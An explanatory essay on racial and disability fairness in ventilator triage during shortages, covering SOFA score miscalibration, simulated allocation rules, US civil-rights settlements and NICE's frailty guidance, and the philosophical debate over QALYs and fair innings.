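*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (2021) drew partly on the same database and covered 166,751 patients, according to *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* (2026). SOFA and two more elaborate scores, APACHE IVa and OASIS, predicted too many deaths in every ethnic group, especially for African American and Hispanic patients. The AUROCs did not differ between groups in this way.

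These records date from before COVID-19, but the gap persisted during the pandemic. Among Hermsen and colleagues' Chicago patients, a model using SOFA alone predicted that 23.6% of Black patients' periods on life support would end in death, and 20.5% did. For white patients, it predicted 22.9%, and the actual figure was 25.9%. Around St. Louis, the model predicted almost the same death rate for both groups, 13.6% for Black patients and 13.7% for white patients, but the actual rates were 12.0% and 14.5%.

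### Who falls into the lower tiers

Two studies examined COVID-19 patients in the Yale New Haven health system in the spring and summer of 2020. They covered the same hospitals over almost the same months, so together they provide little more evidence than one study would.

Roy, Showstark and colleagues (2021) found in *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* that 19% of Black patients and 13% of white patients reached a SOFA score of 6 or more within a day of admission. Many triage plans lower a patient's priority at that score. Yet 11.0% of the Black patients died, compared with 14.5% of the white patients. The researchers concluded that triage by SOFA would have denied care to Black patients who did as well as white patients.

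Age explains much of this. The median Black patient was 62 and the median white patient 75. After Roy and colleagues adjusted for age, SOFA score, other illnesses and several social factors, the odds ratio for death was 1.09, with a margin of error from 0.77 to 1.54. They therefore found no evidence that Black patients died less often than white patients of the same age and score. A protocol that ignores age would still have ranked many Black patients too low.

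Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues (2021), in *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, found that differences in age and health did not fully explain Black patients' higher scores. After adjustment for age, sex, weight, insurance and chronic illness, Black patients had 49% higher odds than white patients of scoring 6 or more. Hispanic patients did not have higher odds.

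Staff at six Boston hospitals gave patients priority scores in April and May 2020 because they expected to run out of intensive care beds, but they never had to use the scores. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) analysed the 498 patients with complete records. The Massachusetts plan, which combined SOFA with points for chronic illness or short life expectancy, put 15.2% of Black patients in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of all other patients.

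Those percentages represent 12 of 79 Black patients and 34 of 419 others, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The difference between Black and white patients was not significant. The plan predicted deaths about equally well for both groups, with AUROCs of 0.76 for Black patients and 0.78 for white patients. Calibration did not detectably differ either, although a study with 79 Black patients could easily miss a difference. The most likely explanation for the difference in priority is that the Black patients were sicker. Of them, 72% had COVID-19, compared with 32% of the white patients, and priority did not differ by race among patients with COVID-19 or among those without it.

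*Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* (Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues, 2021) found no link between race and priority among 1,127 patients at two Florida hospitals. Miller and colleagues object that this study compared only how many patients from each group fell into each priority tier, not how many died. This is a good objection, because in their own data Black and white patients had nearly the same spread of scores, with a median of 4 in both groups, and SOFA still overstated the Black patients' risk.

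Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, even found a slight advantage for Black patients. They studied 3,707 admissions of patients who went on ventilators in a hospital system in Rochester, New York. Black patients had slightly lower average SOFA scores than white patients, 3.46 compared with 3.69. When the researchers simulated a shortage with one ventilator for every two patients, ranking by SOFA gave ventilators to 51.8% of Black patients and 49.7% of white patients. They suspect the result reflects who comes to their hospitals, since another large hospital system in Rochester may treat more of the Black and Hispanic patients in poor health.

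Black patients have higher SOFA scores at some hospitals but not at others, so a state could not assume that its protocol would have the same effect everywhere. The evidence that SOFA overstates Black patients' risk of death is more consistent, at least in analyses that don't adjust for age.

### Creatinine

Creatinine is a waste product from muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, and SOFA assigns up to four points when it is high. Miller and colleagues note that Black patients have higher average creatinine than white patients with the same kidney function. Chronic kidney disease is also more common among Black patients; in their data, 20.4% had a history of kidney disease, compared with 11.9% of white patients. SOFA gives the same points for a high creatinine level whether it has lasted for years or results from sudden kidney failure.

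The table shows how this can move a patient down a tier, using invented risks for two hypothetical patients. Both have the same pneumonia, and it has not made either patient's kidneys worse.

| | Healthy kidneys | Chronic kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine before the illness and now, mg/dL | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Points for the other five organ systems | 6 | 6 |
| Kidney points | 0 | 2 |
| SOFA score | 6 | 8 |
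| Risk of death implied by the score | 30% | 36% |
| Real risk of death | 30% | 31% |
| New York tier | highest | middle |

The two patients have almost the same chance of survival, but the one with kidney disease now ranks behind everyone in the top tier, including patients who score 7 and whose actual risk of death is, say, 33%.

Miller and colleagues tested each organ system separately. Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than white patients with the same kidney points, which fits the creatinine explanation. They had 9% higher odds of death than white patients with the same blood clotting points, and the other four systems showed no clear difference. Creatinine is therefore the best-supported cause within the score.

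### Age, chronic illness and late arrival

SOFA also leaves out age, and Black patients tend to become critically ill younger. In Miller and colleagues' data, they were nearly eight years younger on average. Adjusting for age, chronic illness and diagnosis narrowed the racial gap but did not remove it. The researchers suggest that long-term hardship may change how the body responds to illness, though they could not test this with their data.

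Some protocols add points for chronic illness. Poor housing, little preventive care and unsafe work make diabetes, heart disease and kidney disease more likely, so a patient can lose a ventilator because of the effects of these disadvantages, even if the prediction is accurate. In a study by Miller and colleagues, adding chronic illness to the Pennsylvania plan lowered the priority of 9.6% of Black patients and 6.8% of white patients. Under Maryland's plan, which counts only illnesses likely to kill within a year, the figures were 0.2% and 0.1%.

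Massachusetts's first pandemic guidelines, issued on 7 April 2020, scored patients on their chronic illnesses. After protests, the state revised them on 20 April so that doctors instead judged whether each patient was likely to live one year or five years. Riviello and colleagues found no clear racial difference in either the chronic-illness points or the life-expectancy points. But the study included fewer than 50 Black patients under each version, too few to show whether the change helped.

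Late admission could also raise Black patients' scores. Tolchin and colleagues suggest that discrimination makes some Black patients distrust hospitals and delay seeking care, or that hospitals admit them only when they are sicker. In their data, scores were not clearly higher for Hispanic patients, uninsured patients or patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. They take this as a hint that the cause is specific to Black patients and not simply poverty.

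They call the idea tentative, and the evidence for it is weak. Insurance is a crude measure of poverty, and although Medicaid patients had an estimated 35% higher odds of a high score, the margin of error was wide enough to include a large effect or none. Late arrival also can't easily explain why a score overstates risk, because arriving with failing organs raises both the score and the actual danger.

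### Possible corrections

Dropping creatinine is the simplest change. When Ashana and colleagues removed it, SOFA's racial miscalibration shrank but did not disappear. Colorado adopted a modified SOFA score in 2021 to reduce the bias thought to come from creatinine. But a score without creatinine misses sudden kidney failure, which is a grave sign. Doctors could instead count only the rise in creatinine above a patient's usual level, but that requires an earlier blood test, which patients with little access to care are less likely to have had.

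Ashana and colleagues also tested an alternative to SOFA, version 2 of the Laboratory-based Acute Physiology Score (LAPS2). It was better calibrated than SOFA but erred in the same directions, predicting too many deaths among Black patients and too few among white patients.

Adding age to the SOFA score, as Hermsen and colleagues propose, improves predictions more for white patients than for Black patients. Around St. Louis, it lowered the predicted death rate for Black patients only from 13.6% to 13.4%, still well above the actual rate of 12.0%. In Chicago, their predicted rate fell from 23.6% to 22.7%, but the actual rate was 20.5%.

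The most recent test used SOFA-2, the 2025 revision, which still counts creatinine. Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, applied it to 64,015 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. The AUROC was 0.79 for Black patients and 0.77 for white patients, and calibration differed only modestly among recorded racial groups. The largest error was for Hispanic patients, whose odds of death were about 23% lower than predicted.

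That is encouraging, but the hospital had no record of race for 14.3% of the patients. Of these, 14.1% died, compared with 7.2% of all patients, and their odds of death were nearly twice what SOFA-2 predicted. If many of them were Black, the results for patients with a recorded race could be misleading. Ellen and colleagues did not test the old score on the same patients, so it is unclear whether the revision removed a bias or this hospital had less bias to begin with.

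A state could also set different cut-offs for Black and white patients. The two-point shift that Miller and colleagues used to measure the problem would make the odds of death equal among the Black and white patients who qualify. Hermsen and colleagues reject race as an input for practical, political and legal reasons, and argue for repairing the score instead. A medical reason to repair it is that the shift would help many Black patients whose kidneys are healthy, but would not help white patients with chronic kidney disease, whom SOFA misjudges in the same way as Black patients with the disease.

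Tolchin and colleagues suggest giving slightly higher priority to patients who live in a deprived neighbourhood, as measured by the Area Deprivation Index. The Yale studies did not test the effect of doing this. Miller and colleagues mention using a neighbourhood index only to break ties, as a US plan for distributing vaccines did. They also mention reserving some ventilators for patients from disadvantaged areas and ranking patients separately within each pool.

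Neighbourhood points would mainly compensate for past disadvantage, and would be a poor way to correct a faulty prediction. In Riviello and colleagues' Boston data, patients from the most socially vulnerable areas did not have clearly worse priority scores, but they were much more likely to need a ventilator (60%, compared with 45% of other patients). Points for their address would have given them a better chance of getting one, but some ventilators would then go to people less likely to survive. If a patient with a 35% risk of death goes ahead of one with a 30% risk, 100 such choices would lead to about five more deaths. People who think society owes something to those it has made ill may find that acceptable, particularly when SOFA's predictions are so uncertain that a difference of five percentage points means little.

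### Why a calibrated score can still make unequal errors

Even if the SOFA score were corrected to be well calibrated in every group, triage based on it could still deny ventilators to a larger share of the Black patients who would have survived than of the other patients who would have survived.

In a hypothetical example, groups X and Y each have 100 patients who all need a ventilator. In both groups, 20% of the patients the score rates as low risk die even with a ventilator, as do 60% of those it rates as high risk. Group Y has more high-risk patients than group X, and the hospital has ventilators only for low-risk patients.

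| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 75 | 50 |
| High-risk patients, all refused | 25 | 50 |
| Would survive with a ventilator | 70 | 60 |
| Of these, refused | 10 (14%) | 20 (33%) |
| Would die even with a ventilator | 30 | 40 |
| Of these, given a ventilator | 15 (50%) | 10 (25%) |

Among patients whom a ventilator could have saved, those in group Y are more than twice as likely to be refused one as those in group X. Group X also receives more of the ventilators that go to patients they do not save.

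This is not a quirk of the numbers. Let p be the share of a group who would die even with a ventilator, and v the share of refused patients who would. Let T be the share of patients beyond saving whom the hospital refuses, and F the share of potential survivors it refuses. Counting the refused patients in two ways gives

F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × T

For group X, this is 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.5, or 14%. Calibration makes v the same in both groups, here 60%. If p differs, F and T cannot both be equal across the groups unless the hospital refuses nobody or everyone it refuses would have died. Similarly, if a score with many levels is calibrated in two groups with different death rates, and its predictions are imperfect, the groups cannot have both the same average score among survivors and the same average score among those who die.

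To make the errors equal, the hospital would have to give some high-risk patients in group Y a ventilator ahead of low-risk patients in group X. Each swap would save 0.4 fewer lives on average, because the recipient's chance of survival would fall from 80% to 40%. The case for calibration is that it treats patients with the same chance of survival alike and saves the most lives. The case for equal error rates is that people who could have lived should not face a higher chance of refusal because their group is sicker, especially if injustice made it sicker.

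Boston may be a real example. Riviello and colleagues simulated a shortage in which only the highest priority group of the 244 patients who had gone on ventilators received one. Of the 41 Black patients, 18 (44%) survived on a ventilator but would have been refused one under the plan, compared with 58 of the 203 other patients (29%). The plan's calibration was similar for Black and white patients, so fixing its predictions might not have narrowed this gap much.

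Ashana and Miller found that SOFA ranked some Black patients behind others who were more likely to die. Correcting these errors would be fairer and would also save more lives. A hospital has to choose between the two standards only for the differences that remain once its predictions are right.

### Lotteries and first come, first served

Some critics of SOFA would replace it with a lottery among all patients who need a ventilator. Every patient would have the same chance of getting one, so error rates would, on average, be equal across groups. For example, if there were enough ventilators for half the patients, about half the potential survivors in each group would go without one.

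Equal chances did not produce equal survival, however, in Herington and colleagues' simulation. A lottery gave ventilators to half of each group, but age-adjusted survival was 41.2% for Black patients, 42.5% for white patients and 44.7% for Hispanic patients. A lottery also does not change who needs a ventilator. If Black people are more likely to catch a disease and become gravely ill with it, a larger share of the city's Black residents than of its other residents will lose the draw.

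A lottery also leads to more deaths. When Riviello and colleagues simulated a shortage with only as many ventilators as there were patients in the top priority group, a lottery led to 88 additional deaths and the Massachusetts plan to 76, a gap that chance could explain. In a milder shortage, with 30 ventilators too few, the lottery led to 23 additional deaths and the plan to 8. The lottery did not consistently reduce deaths among Black patients or any other racial group.

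In Rochester, ranking patients by the full SOFA score saved 41 more Black patients per 1,000 and 12 more white patients per 1,000 than a lottery would have. New York's plan, which uses broad tiers, had more equal benefits, saving 16 and 14 more. Herington and colleagues call choosing New York's plan in such a case "levelling down", because it saves many fewer Black patients and hardly any more white patients. Their argument depends on Rochester's unusual mix of patients, and it would be weaker in a hospital where SOFA ranks Black patients lower.

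First come, first served, which hospitals use by default in normal times, favours people who live near a hospital, have transport, know when to seek help and trust the staff, even though it looks neutral. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating crisis triage*, warn that it may penalise groups with poor access to care. If Tolchin and colleagues are right that Black patients arrive later, those patients would have higher SOFA scores on arrival and would also find fewer ventilators free.

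Walsh and colleagues have built a simulation that could compare these effects more directly. It replays the spring of 2020 in a New York City hospital system with 2,365 ventilated patients, under eight rules, including a lottery, several state plans, and first come, first served. Unlike the Boston and Rochester simulations, it reassesses patients every day and can take ventilators away. The researchers want to find out, among other things, whether points for chronic illness worsen social disparities, but they had not published results when they described the method in May 2026.

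## Disability, age and the dispute over QALYs

Points for chronic illness also count against many disabled people. In March 2020 US disability groups began complaining to the Office for Civil Rights at the US health department (HHS) that state triage plans gave disabled patients the lowest priority or excluded them. *Resolution of Federal Civil Rights Complaint Raises the Bar* (2020), a statement by the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF), reports nearly a dozen complaints from one coalition of advocates. The office enforces Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which forbids organisations that receive federal money, including nearly all US hospitals, to discriminate against disabled people.

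### What the US states changed

Alabama's 2010 criteria were the bluntest, excluding people with particular intellectual or cognitive disabilities from ventilators, according to the Center for Public Representation, a legal group that helped bring the complaint. A person with a severe intellectual disability can have a healthy heart and kidneys and a good chance of surviving pneumonia, so the exclusion had little to do with predicted survival. HHS (2020) was also concerned that the criteria treated age as a possible reason to exclude patients.

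On 28 March the civil rights office told hospitals in a bulletin that they could not give disabled or older people the lowest priority, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program*. Alabama withdrew its policy by 8 April. HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) calls the Alabama case the office's first enforcement action after the bulletin.

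Pennsylvania settled a week later, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020). Connecticut also settled, and Tennessee followed in June. HealthLeaders, a trade news outlet, reported that Tennessee deleted its list of excluded diagnoses and stopped counting long-term life expectancy, so that doctors would consider only the risk of imminent death.

The revised plans dealt with four grounds for giving a patient lower priority:

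| Ground | Why disabled people objected | What the revised plans say |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | It ignores the patient's own chance of survival | Doctors assess each patient on objective medical evidence (Tennessee, Pennsylvania) |
| Long-term life expectancy | Many disabilities shorten life without making pneumonia deadlier | Only imminent death counts (Tennessee) |
| Expected quality of life | Others may rate a disabled person's life lower than that person does | Doctors may not use such judgements to deny care (Pennsylvania) |
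| Heavy or long use of resources | Some disabled patients need a ventilator for longer | Extra need due to age or disability does not lower priority (Tennessee) |

These changes have different drawbacks. Suppose two patients each have a 70% chance of surviving pneumonia on a ventilator. If they survive, one, who has muscular dystrophy, can expect to live 10 more years, and the other can expect 40. Under Tennessee's new rule they tie. Tossing a coin instead of always choosing the second patient loses an average of 10.5 life-years per choice, but the expected number of survivors stays the same because both patients have the same chance of surviving.

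Ignoring how much of a resource each patient will use can reduce the number of lives saved. If one patient needs the ventilator for 20 days and two others need it for 10 days each, treating the first saves 0.7 lives on average, while treating the other two in turn saves 1.4.

Tennessee also agreed that doctors should adjust the SOFA score where a disability distorts it. SOFA's points for the brain come from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives 1 to 5 of its 15 points for speech. A fully alert patient who has never been able to speak therefore scores 11, which adds two SOFA points. If the other organs add six, the total is 8 instead of 6, and the patient falls from the top tier to the middle one under New York's plan. Chronic kidney disease distorts the SOFA score in a similar way.

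HHS closed the Tennessee complaint without finding liability. The settlements show what the civil rights office would accept in 2020, but they are not rulings that the old clauses were illegal.

### NICE and the frailty scale

England had a similar dispute over the Clinical Frailty Scale, which runs from 1 for very fit people to 9 for the terminally ill. The score depends largely on how much help a person needs with everyday tasks. Specialists developed the scale for older people, in whom needing help with shopping and cooking is often a sign of failing health. A healthy 25-year-old with a learning disability may always have needed that help, and could score 5 or more without being any more likely to die.

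On 20 March 2020 NICE published its *COVID-19 rapid guideline* on critical care. In the guideline's flowchart, NICE told hospitals to score the frailty of every adult they admitted. It classed patients who scored below 5 as "less frail". For those who scored 5 or above, doctors had to consider whether critical care was appropriate, taking into account the patient's wishes, other illnesses and how sick the patient was.

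The solicitors Hodge Jones & Allen say in *NICE amends Covid-19 critical care guideline after judicial review challenge* that they sent NICE a letter before claim, the formal step before asking a court to review a public body's decision. The National Autistic Society also raised the problem. Paul Chrisp of NICE replied to the society by email, "That consequence was not intended." The UK's Covid-19 inquiry published the email in 2024.

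On 25 March, NICE changed its advice so that doctors should no longer use the scale for younger people or for people with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities or autism, according to the change log in NICE (2020). These patients would get an individual assessment, and for everyone else the scale became one part of a wider assessment. The revised flowchart, which the law firm Hempsons reproduced in *Coronavirus and Critical Care* (2020), sets the age limit at 65. The learning disability charity Mencap (2020) welcomed the revision, saying it made clear that doctors should never use the scale on anyone under 65.

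NICE (2025) told the inquiry that it had corrected the guideline within five days, that a newsletter about the change reached over 40,000 people, and that it knew of no complaint about the new wording. This evidence does not show how many doctors used the first version before or after the correction.

In both countries, the remedy replaced a fixed rule with a doctor's judgement of each patient. This removes an error that affected everyone with a given diagnosis, but a doctor who underrates disabled people's lives can still make the same error case by case. Researchers also cannot check an unwritten judgement against death rates the way they have checked SOFA.

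### Double jeopardy

None of these plans multiplied survival by a quality weight, so the 2020 dispute was not strictly about QALYs. But the objections were much older, and the best-known version is the British philosopher John Harris's attack on QALYs.

Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, accepts using QALYs to choose between treatments for a single patient. If a patient would rather have one healthy year than three years of severe discomfort, QALYs correctly identify the better treatment. Harris denies that this preference settles which of two patients to save, because a person can hold it about their own life without agreeing that someone else should get a healthy year while they die.

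One of Harris's examples concerns length of life rather than its quality. Seven people will die without treatment. Six of them would gain a year each, and the seventh, George, would gain seven years from an operation that costs five times as much as each of theirs. Maximising QALYs favours George, because the same money would give the others only five years in total. Harris calls this sacrificing six lives for one, although the money would save only five of the others. His objection, that each of them wants to go on living as much as George does, applies equally to five.

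The "double jeopardy" argument holds that QALYs disadvantage disabled people twice. Suppose an accident victim would survive with treatment but have paraplegia, while another patient who needs the same treatment would live in perfect health for about five years and then die. If the quality weight for paraplegia is low enough, allocating by QALYs gives the treatment to the other patient. The accident has already made the victim's life worse, and that worse life then becomes a reason to let her die.

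Harris concluded that a health service should save as many lives as it can, not as many life-years, and should choose between people without preferring anyone for their quality of life or life expectancy. He admitted having no satisfactory method for choosing this way. Alan Williams, the economist whose work Harris attacked, replied in the same issue that a given improvement in health is worth the same whoever gets it, and that a service should provide it unless doing so prevents a greater improvement for someone else. Williams objected that Harris's view gives everyone an equal right to be kept alive, however poor their prognosis and whatever others must give up.

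### How the weight works, in numbers

*How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People With Disabilities* (John, Millum and Wasserman, 2016) describes two cases. In the first, Valentina and Deepak both need a liver and would each live 20 years with one. Valentina is otherwise healthy, while Deepak is paraplegic, a condition that one study gave a weight of 0.55. In the second, Yin and Sam have been in an accident. Both will live 40 years with or without surgery, but surgery would save Yin from paraplegia and Sam from an unstable ankle.

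| Treatment | Effect | QALYs gained | Life-years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver for Valentina | 20 years at 1.0 instead of death | 20 | 20 |
| Liver for Deepak | 20 years at 0.55 instead of death | 11 | 20 |
| Surgery for Yin | 40 years at 1.0 instead of 0.55 | 18 | 0 |
| Surgery for Sam | 40 years at 1.0 instead of 0.80 | 8 | 0 |

If two patients would gain the same number of years from treatment, ranking them by quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) always puts a patient whose disability lowers their quality-of-life score below one without a disability. Counting every added year equally ranks them the same, but it also gives no value to preventing lifelong paraplegia, except for any years of life that adds. Health economists call this dilemma the QALY trap.

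The difficulty lies in the judgements themselves, so a better formula cannot remove it. Most people think that saving Deepak is as good as saving Valentina, and that saving Deepak and curing the paraplegia would be better than only saving Deepak. Together these judgements imply that saving and curing Deepak is better than saving Valentina, although either choice leaves one person alive and in full health. John and colleagues know of no philosopher who accepts that conclusion. Rejecting it means giving up either one of the judgements or the assumption that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next.

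Disability can also lower a patient's QALYs by shortening life. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* (2025) separates this effect from that of the lower quality-of-life weight. In its example, treatment gives a patient without a disability 20 years at a weight of 1, or 20 QALYs, and a patient with a disability 15 years at a weight of 0.8, or 12 QALYs. Of the 8-QALY difference, 5 come from the shorter life and 3 from the lower weight. Counting every year of life equally removes only the 3 QALYs due to the weight. Tennessee's rule against considering long-term life expectancy also removes the 5 due to the shorter life.

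The weights themselves are open to dispute. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, points out that they reflect the preferences of the general public, while patients usually consider their own lives well worth living. Some systems give a few health states a negative weight, meaning worse than death. Ten more years in a state weighted −0.1 count as a loss of one QALY, even if the patient wants those years. Asking patients instead would probably raise the weights for many disabilities, but it would also reduce the measured benefit of curing them. If Yin's condition were weighted at 0.9 instead of 0.55, the surgery would be worth 4 QALYs instead of 18 and would rank behind Sam's.

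### Choosing without knowing who you are

Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson replied to Harris in *Double Jeopardy and the Use of QALYs in Health Care Allocation* (1995). Pomona College's *QALY cases* (2015) works through their examples with numbers. Karen is paraplegic and Lisa has a limp. For 40 years, treatment would raise Karen's quality of life from 0.50 to 0.75, a gain of 10 QALYs, and Lisa's from 0.95 to 1.00, a gain of 2. QALYs favour Karen here, so they do not always work against disabled people.

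They do when the treatment saves lives. Michelle and Nina have the same conditions as Karen and Lisa, and both need a heart transplant. Michelle would gain 20 QALYs from it and Nina 38. Singer and colleagues compare them with Otto and Richard, who need the same transplant. Both men would be in full health afterwards, but Otto would live 20 years and Richard 38. In *QALYs and fairness*, Green and Vargas spell out the challenge: if it is fair to prefer Richard, why is it unfair to prefer Nina? Harris can answer that preferring Richard is unfair too, but that becomes hard to defend if Otto would live only a month.

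To settle the matter, Singer and colleagues borrow the "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. They argue that self-interested people would want the heart to go to whoever would benefit most from it. Pomona College's course notes, *QALYs and the original position*, add a calculation that, according to the notes, is missing from the argument. Someone with an even chance of being Otto or Richard can expect 0.5 × 38 = 19 years if Richard always gets the heart, but only 14.5 if a coin decides. The figures for Michelle and Nina are the same, but in QALYs instead of years.

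Harris replied that everyone has an equal interest in continuing to live, and that people who do not know which patient they are have no reason to prefer saving one over the other. But the calculation shows that they do have a reason if they care about their expected QALYs. Harris also noted that Rawls himself thought people behind the veil would choose the rule whose worst outcome is least bad, not the one with the highest average.

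John and colleagues show how much depends on this. A person behind the veil is choosing between whole lives, and an allocation rule decides how long each life will be. They assume that the two patients are 40 and would each live another 40 years if saved. One has a quality of life of 0.55 throughout and the other 1.0. The lifetime totals are then:

| Who is saved | Lifetime QALYs if you are the disabled patient | If you are the other patient | Average |
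|---|---|---|---|
| The disabled patient | 44 | 40 | 42 |
| The other patient | 22 | 80 | 51 |

Saving the non-disabled patient gives a higher average number of QALYs, but with a 50% chance of a life worth only 22. Saving the disabled patient guarantees at least 40. A cautious person could reasonably choose the guarantee, so the veil of ignorance supports using QALYs only for people who already think the average is what matters.

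The last exchange was about Harris's earlier argument that QALYs make only half the people behind the veil eligible for survival, while a random draw makes all of them eligible. In *Another peep behind the veil*, McKie, Kuhse and colleagues (1996) reply that being certain of an even chance is still only having an even chance, and that a random draw may waste resources. In *Would Aristotle have played Russian roulette?*, Harris (1996) accuses them of confusing chance with probability and argues that it is unfair to discriminate against people disadvantaged by their genes.

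McKie and colleagues are right that behind the veil of ignorance, when two patients need one heart, each person has one chance in two whether QALYs or a coin toss decides. But real patients know who they are. Michelle has no chance of getting the heart under QALYs and an even chance under a coin toss. If she was born paraplegic, there was never a time when she could have expected to benefit from the QALY rule.

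### Ways out of the trap

Beckstead and Ord (2013), in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, would accept that a disabled patient can have a weaker claim to treatment. In their example, as John and colleagues report it, two 20-year-olds have the same fatal disease and only one can be treated. With treatment, Alice would live 45 years, blind. Beth could have either 60 years blind or 35 years with full sight, and after much thought she strongly prefers the 35.

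Each choice has a drawback. Treating Alice gives 45 blind years to one person when another could have had 60. Giving Beth the 60 years overrides her wishes for no one's benefit. Giving Beth the 35 years favors a shorter sighted life over a longer blind one, which looks like discrimination against Alice. Beckstead and Ord think the last option is the least bad.

John and colleagues reply that it is sometimes right to choose a smaller benefit for someone who is worse off. They favour a moderate "prioritarianism", in which a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Deepak's 11 QALYs would need a weight of about 1.8 to equal Valentina's 20. Treatments that improve quality of life would still count, so this avoids the trap. But someone has to choose the weight, and Deepak would get priority at a weight of 2 but not at 1.5.

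### Fair innings

Who counts as worse off depends partly on age. On the "fair innings" argument, everyone is entitled to a normal span of life, say 70 years. Someone who dies at 25 has missed most of that span, so a 25-year-old patient should come before an 80-year-old, who has already had a full share.

The fair innings argument gives priority to patients who have lived fewer years, while maximising life-years gives priority to those who would gain the most years from treatment. Both tend to favour the young, and they are easily confused. But if a 30-year-old would live 10 years with an organ and a 70-year-old would live 15, maximising life-years favours the older patient and fair innings favours the younger.

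Triage scores use age in a third way, as a predictor of death. The formula that Hermsen and colleagues proposed uses age this way. It gives a 70-year-old no lower priority than a 30-year-old with the same total, because their predicted risk is the same. Colorado's tie-break in favour of younger patients comes closer to fair innings, because it applies when patients' scores are already equal.

Harris calls QALYs ageist because saving a younger person nearly always produces more of them. A course of antibiotics may add 60 years to the life of a 20-year-old but only a few to that of a 90-year-old. Defenders usually reply that maximising QALYs counts a year of an older person's life the same as a year of a younger person's, and favours whoever would benefit more, which could be the older patient. Harris would not accept this, because he thinks both patients stand to lose the same thing, the rest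 of their lives.

Fair innings needs a different defence because it can give priority to a patient who would benefit less. Its supporters say that age is unlike race or sex, since everyone who lives long enough is young and then old. They argue that a rule favouring the young therefore treats people equally over their whole lives, improving their chances at 25 and reducing them at 80. This defence applies only to people who live under the rule from the start. Someone who is 80 when a hospital adopts it gets lower priority without having had higher priority when young. A fixed limit is also arbitrary near the cutoff. If the limit were 70, a patient of 69 would have priority over a patient of 71 with the same prognosis.

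The length of a life may also be a poor measure of how much a person has had. In 1997 Alan Williams defended a version of fair innings that counts quality as well as years. On this version, a 60-year-old who has lived from birth with a condition weighted 0.55 has had 33 QALYs, while a healthy 40-year-old has had 40. The disabled patient is further from a fair share and would have the stronger claim, despite being 20 years older. The low weight that reduces the value given to a disabled patient's future years therefore strengthens their claim when it is applied to the years they have already lived.

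### Ranking patients and pricing drugs

Much of the public dispute over QALYs concerns what health systems pay for drugs. NICE compares a treatment's cost with the QALYs it adds and normally recommends it only if the cost per QALY is below a threshold. It does not use this calculation to choose between individual patients.

In drug pricing, payers use the quality weight to limit what they will spend. If the limit is $100,000 per QALY and a drug adds one year of life, a payer will spend up to $100,000 on a patient with a weight of 1 and up to $50,000 on a patient whose condition has a weight of 0.5. Both groups get the drug if the manufacturer accepts the lower price, but the more disabled group goes without it if the manufacturer refuses. When organs are allocated, there is no price to negotiate, and a patient with a low weight loses the organ to someone else.

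Harris objected to the wider use as well. A BBC programme had calculated that £200,000 would buy 10 QALYs from kidney dialysis, 266 from hip replacements or 1,197 from campaigns against smoking. A health service that followed these figures would let kidney patients die. Harris proposed moving money from elsewhere in the national budget, including defence, until everyone in mortal danger could be saved. That is at least possible for dialysis, but more money would not provide enough donor livers.

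In the United States, the main organisation that publishes QALY-based estimates of fair drug prices is the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER). It now also reports the "equal value of life-years gained". This gives each added year the same weight whatever the patient's health, and counts improvements in quality only during the years the patient would have lived anyway. Suppose a drug extends life from 4 years to 10 and raises its quality from 0.5 to 0.8:

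- QALYs gained are 10 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.5 = 6.
- With a weight of 1 for each added year, the equal-value measure gives 6 for the added years and 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 for quality, or 7.2 in total.
- If the drug extended life but left quality at 0.5, it would gain 3 QALYs, or 6 on the equal-value measure.

The equal-value measure thus counts six added years as six, even for disabled patients. But it counts the better quality as 1.2 instead of 3, because it leaves out the improvement during the six added years. A brief by the National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, describes this measure and several alternatives, including "health years in total", which adds up length and quality separately so that neither cancels the other.

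DREDF's *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) argues that reporting the second measure is not enough, because the QALY still reduces coverage of treatments that disabled people rely on. In September 2026, however, the journal *Value in Health* announced a study that found no evidence that using QALYs inherently disadvantages people with disabilities, according to *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* (2026) by ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. Such evidence can help show how QALYs affect disabled people overall, including through treatments like Karen's that QALYs favour, but it cannot change the result for Deepak, which follows from multiplying 20 by 0.55.

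Quality weights have come closer to being used in decisions about individual patients in organ allocation. A US proposal for kidneys would have counted a year on dialysis as less than a full year, and some British liver patients want allocation to take quality of life into account.

### The Section 504 rule and the bills to ban QALYs

Federal law already limited the QALY in drug pricing. The Affordable Care Act bars the government from using QALYs as a threshold for coverage or payment in Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65. PIPC (2023), a patients' lobby group, quotes this provision in its comments to HHS. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 also bars officials negotiating Medicare drug prices from treating extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as worth less.

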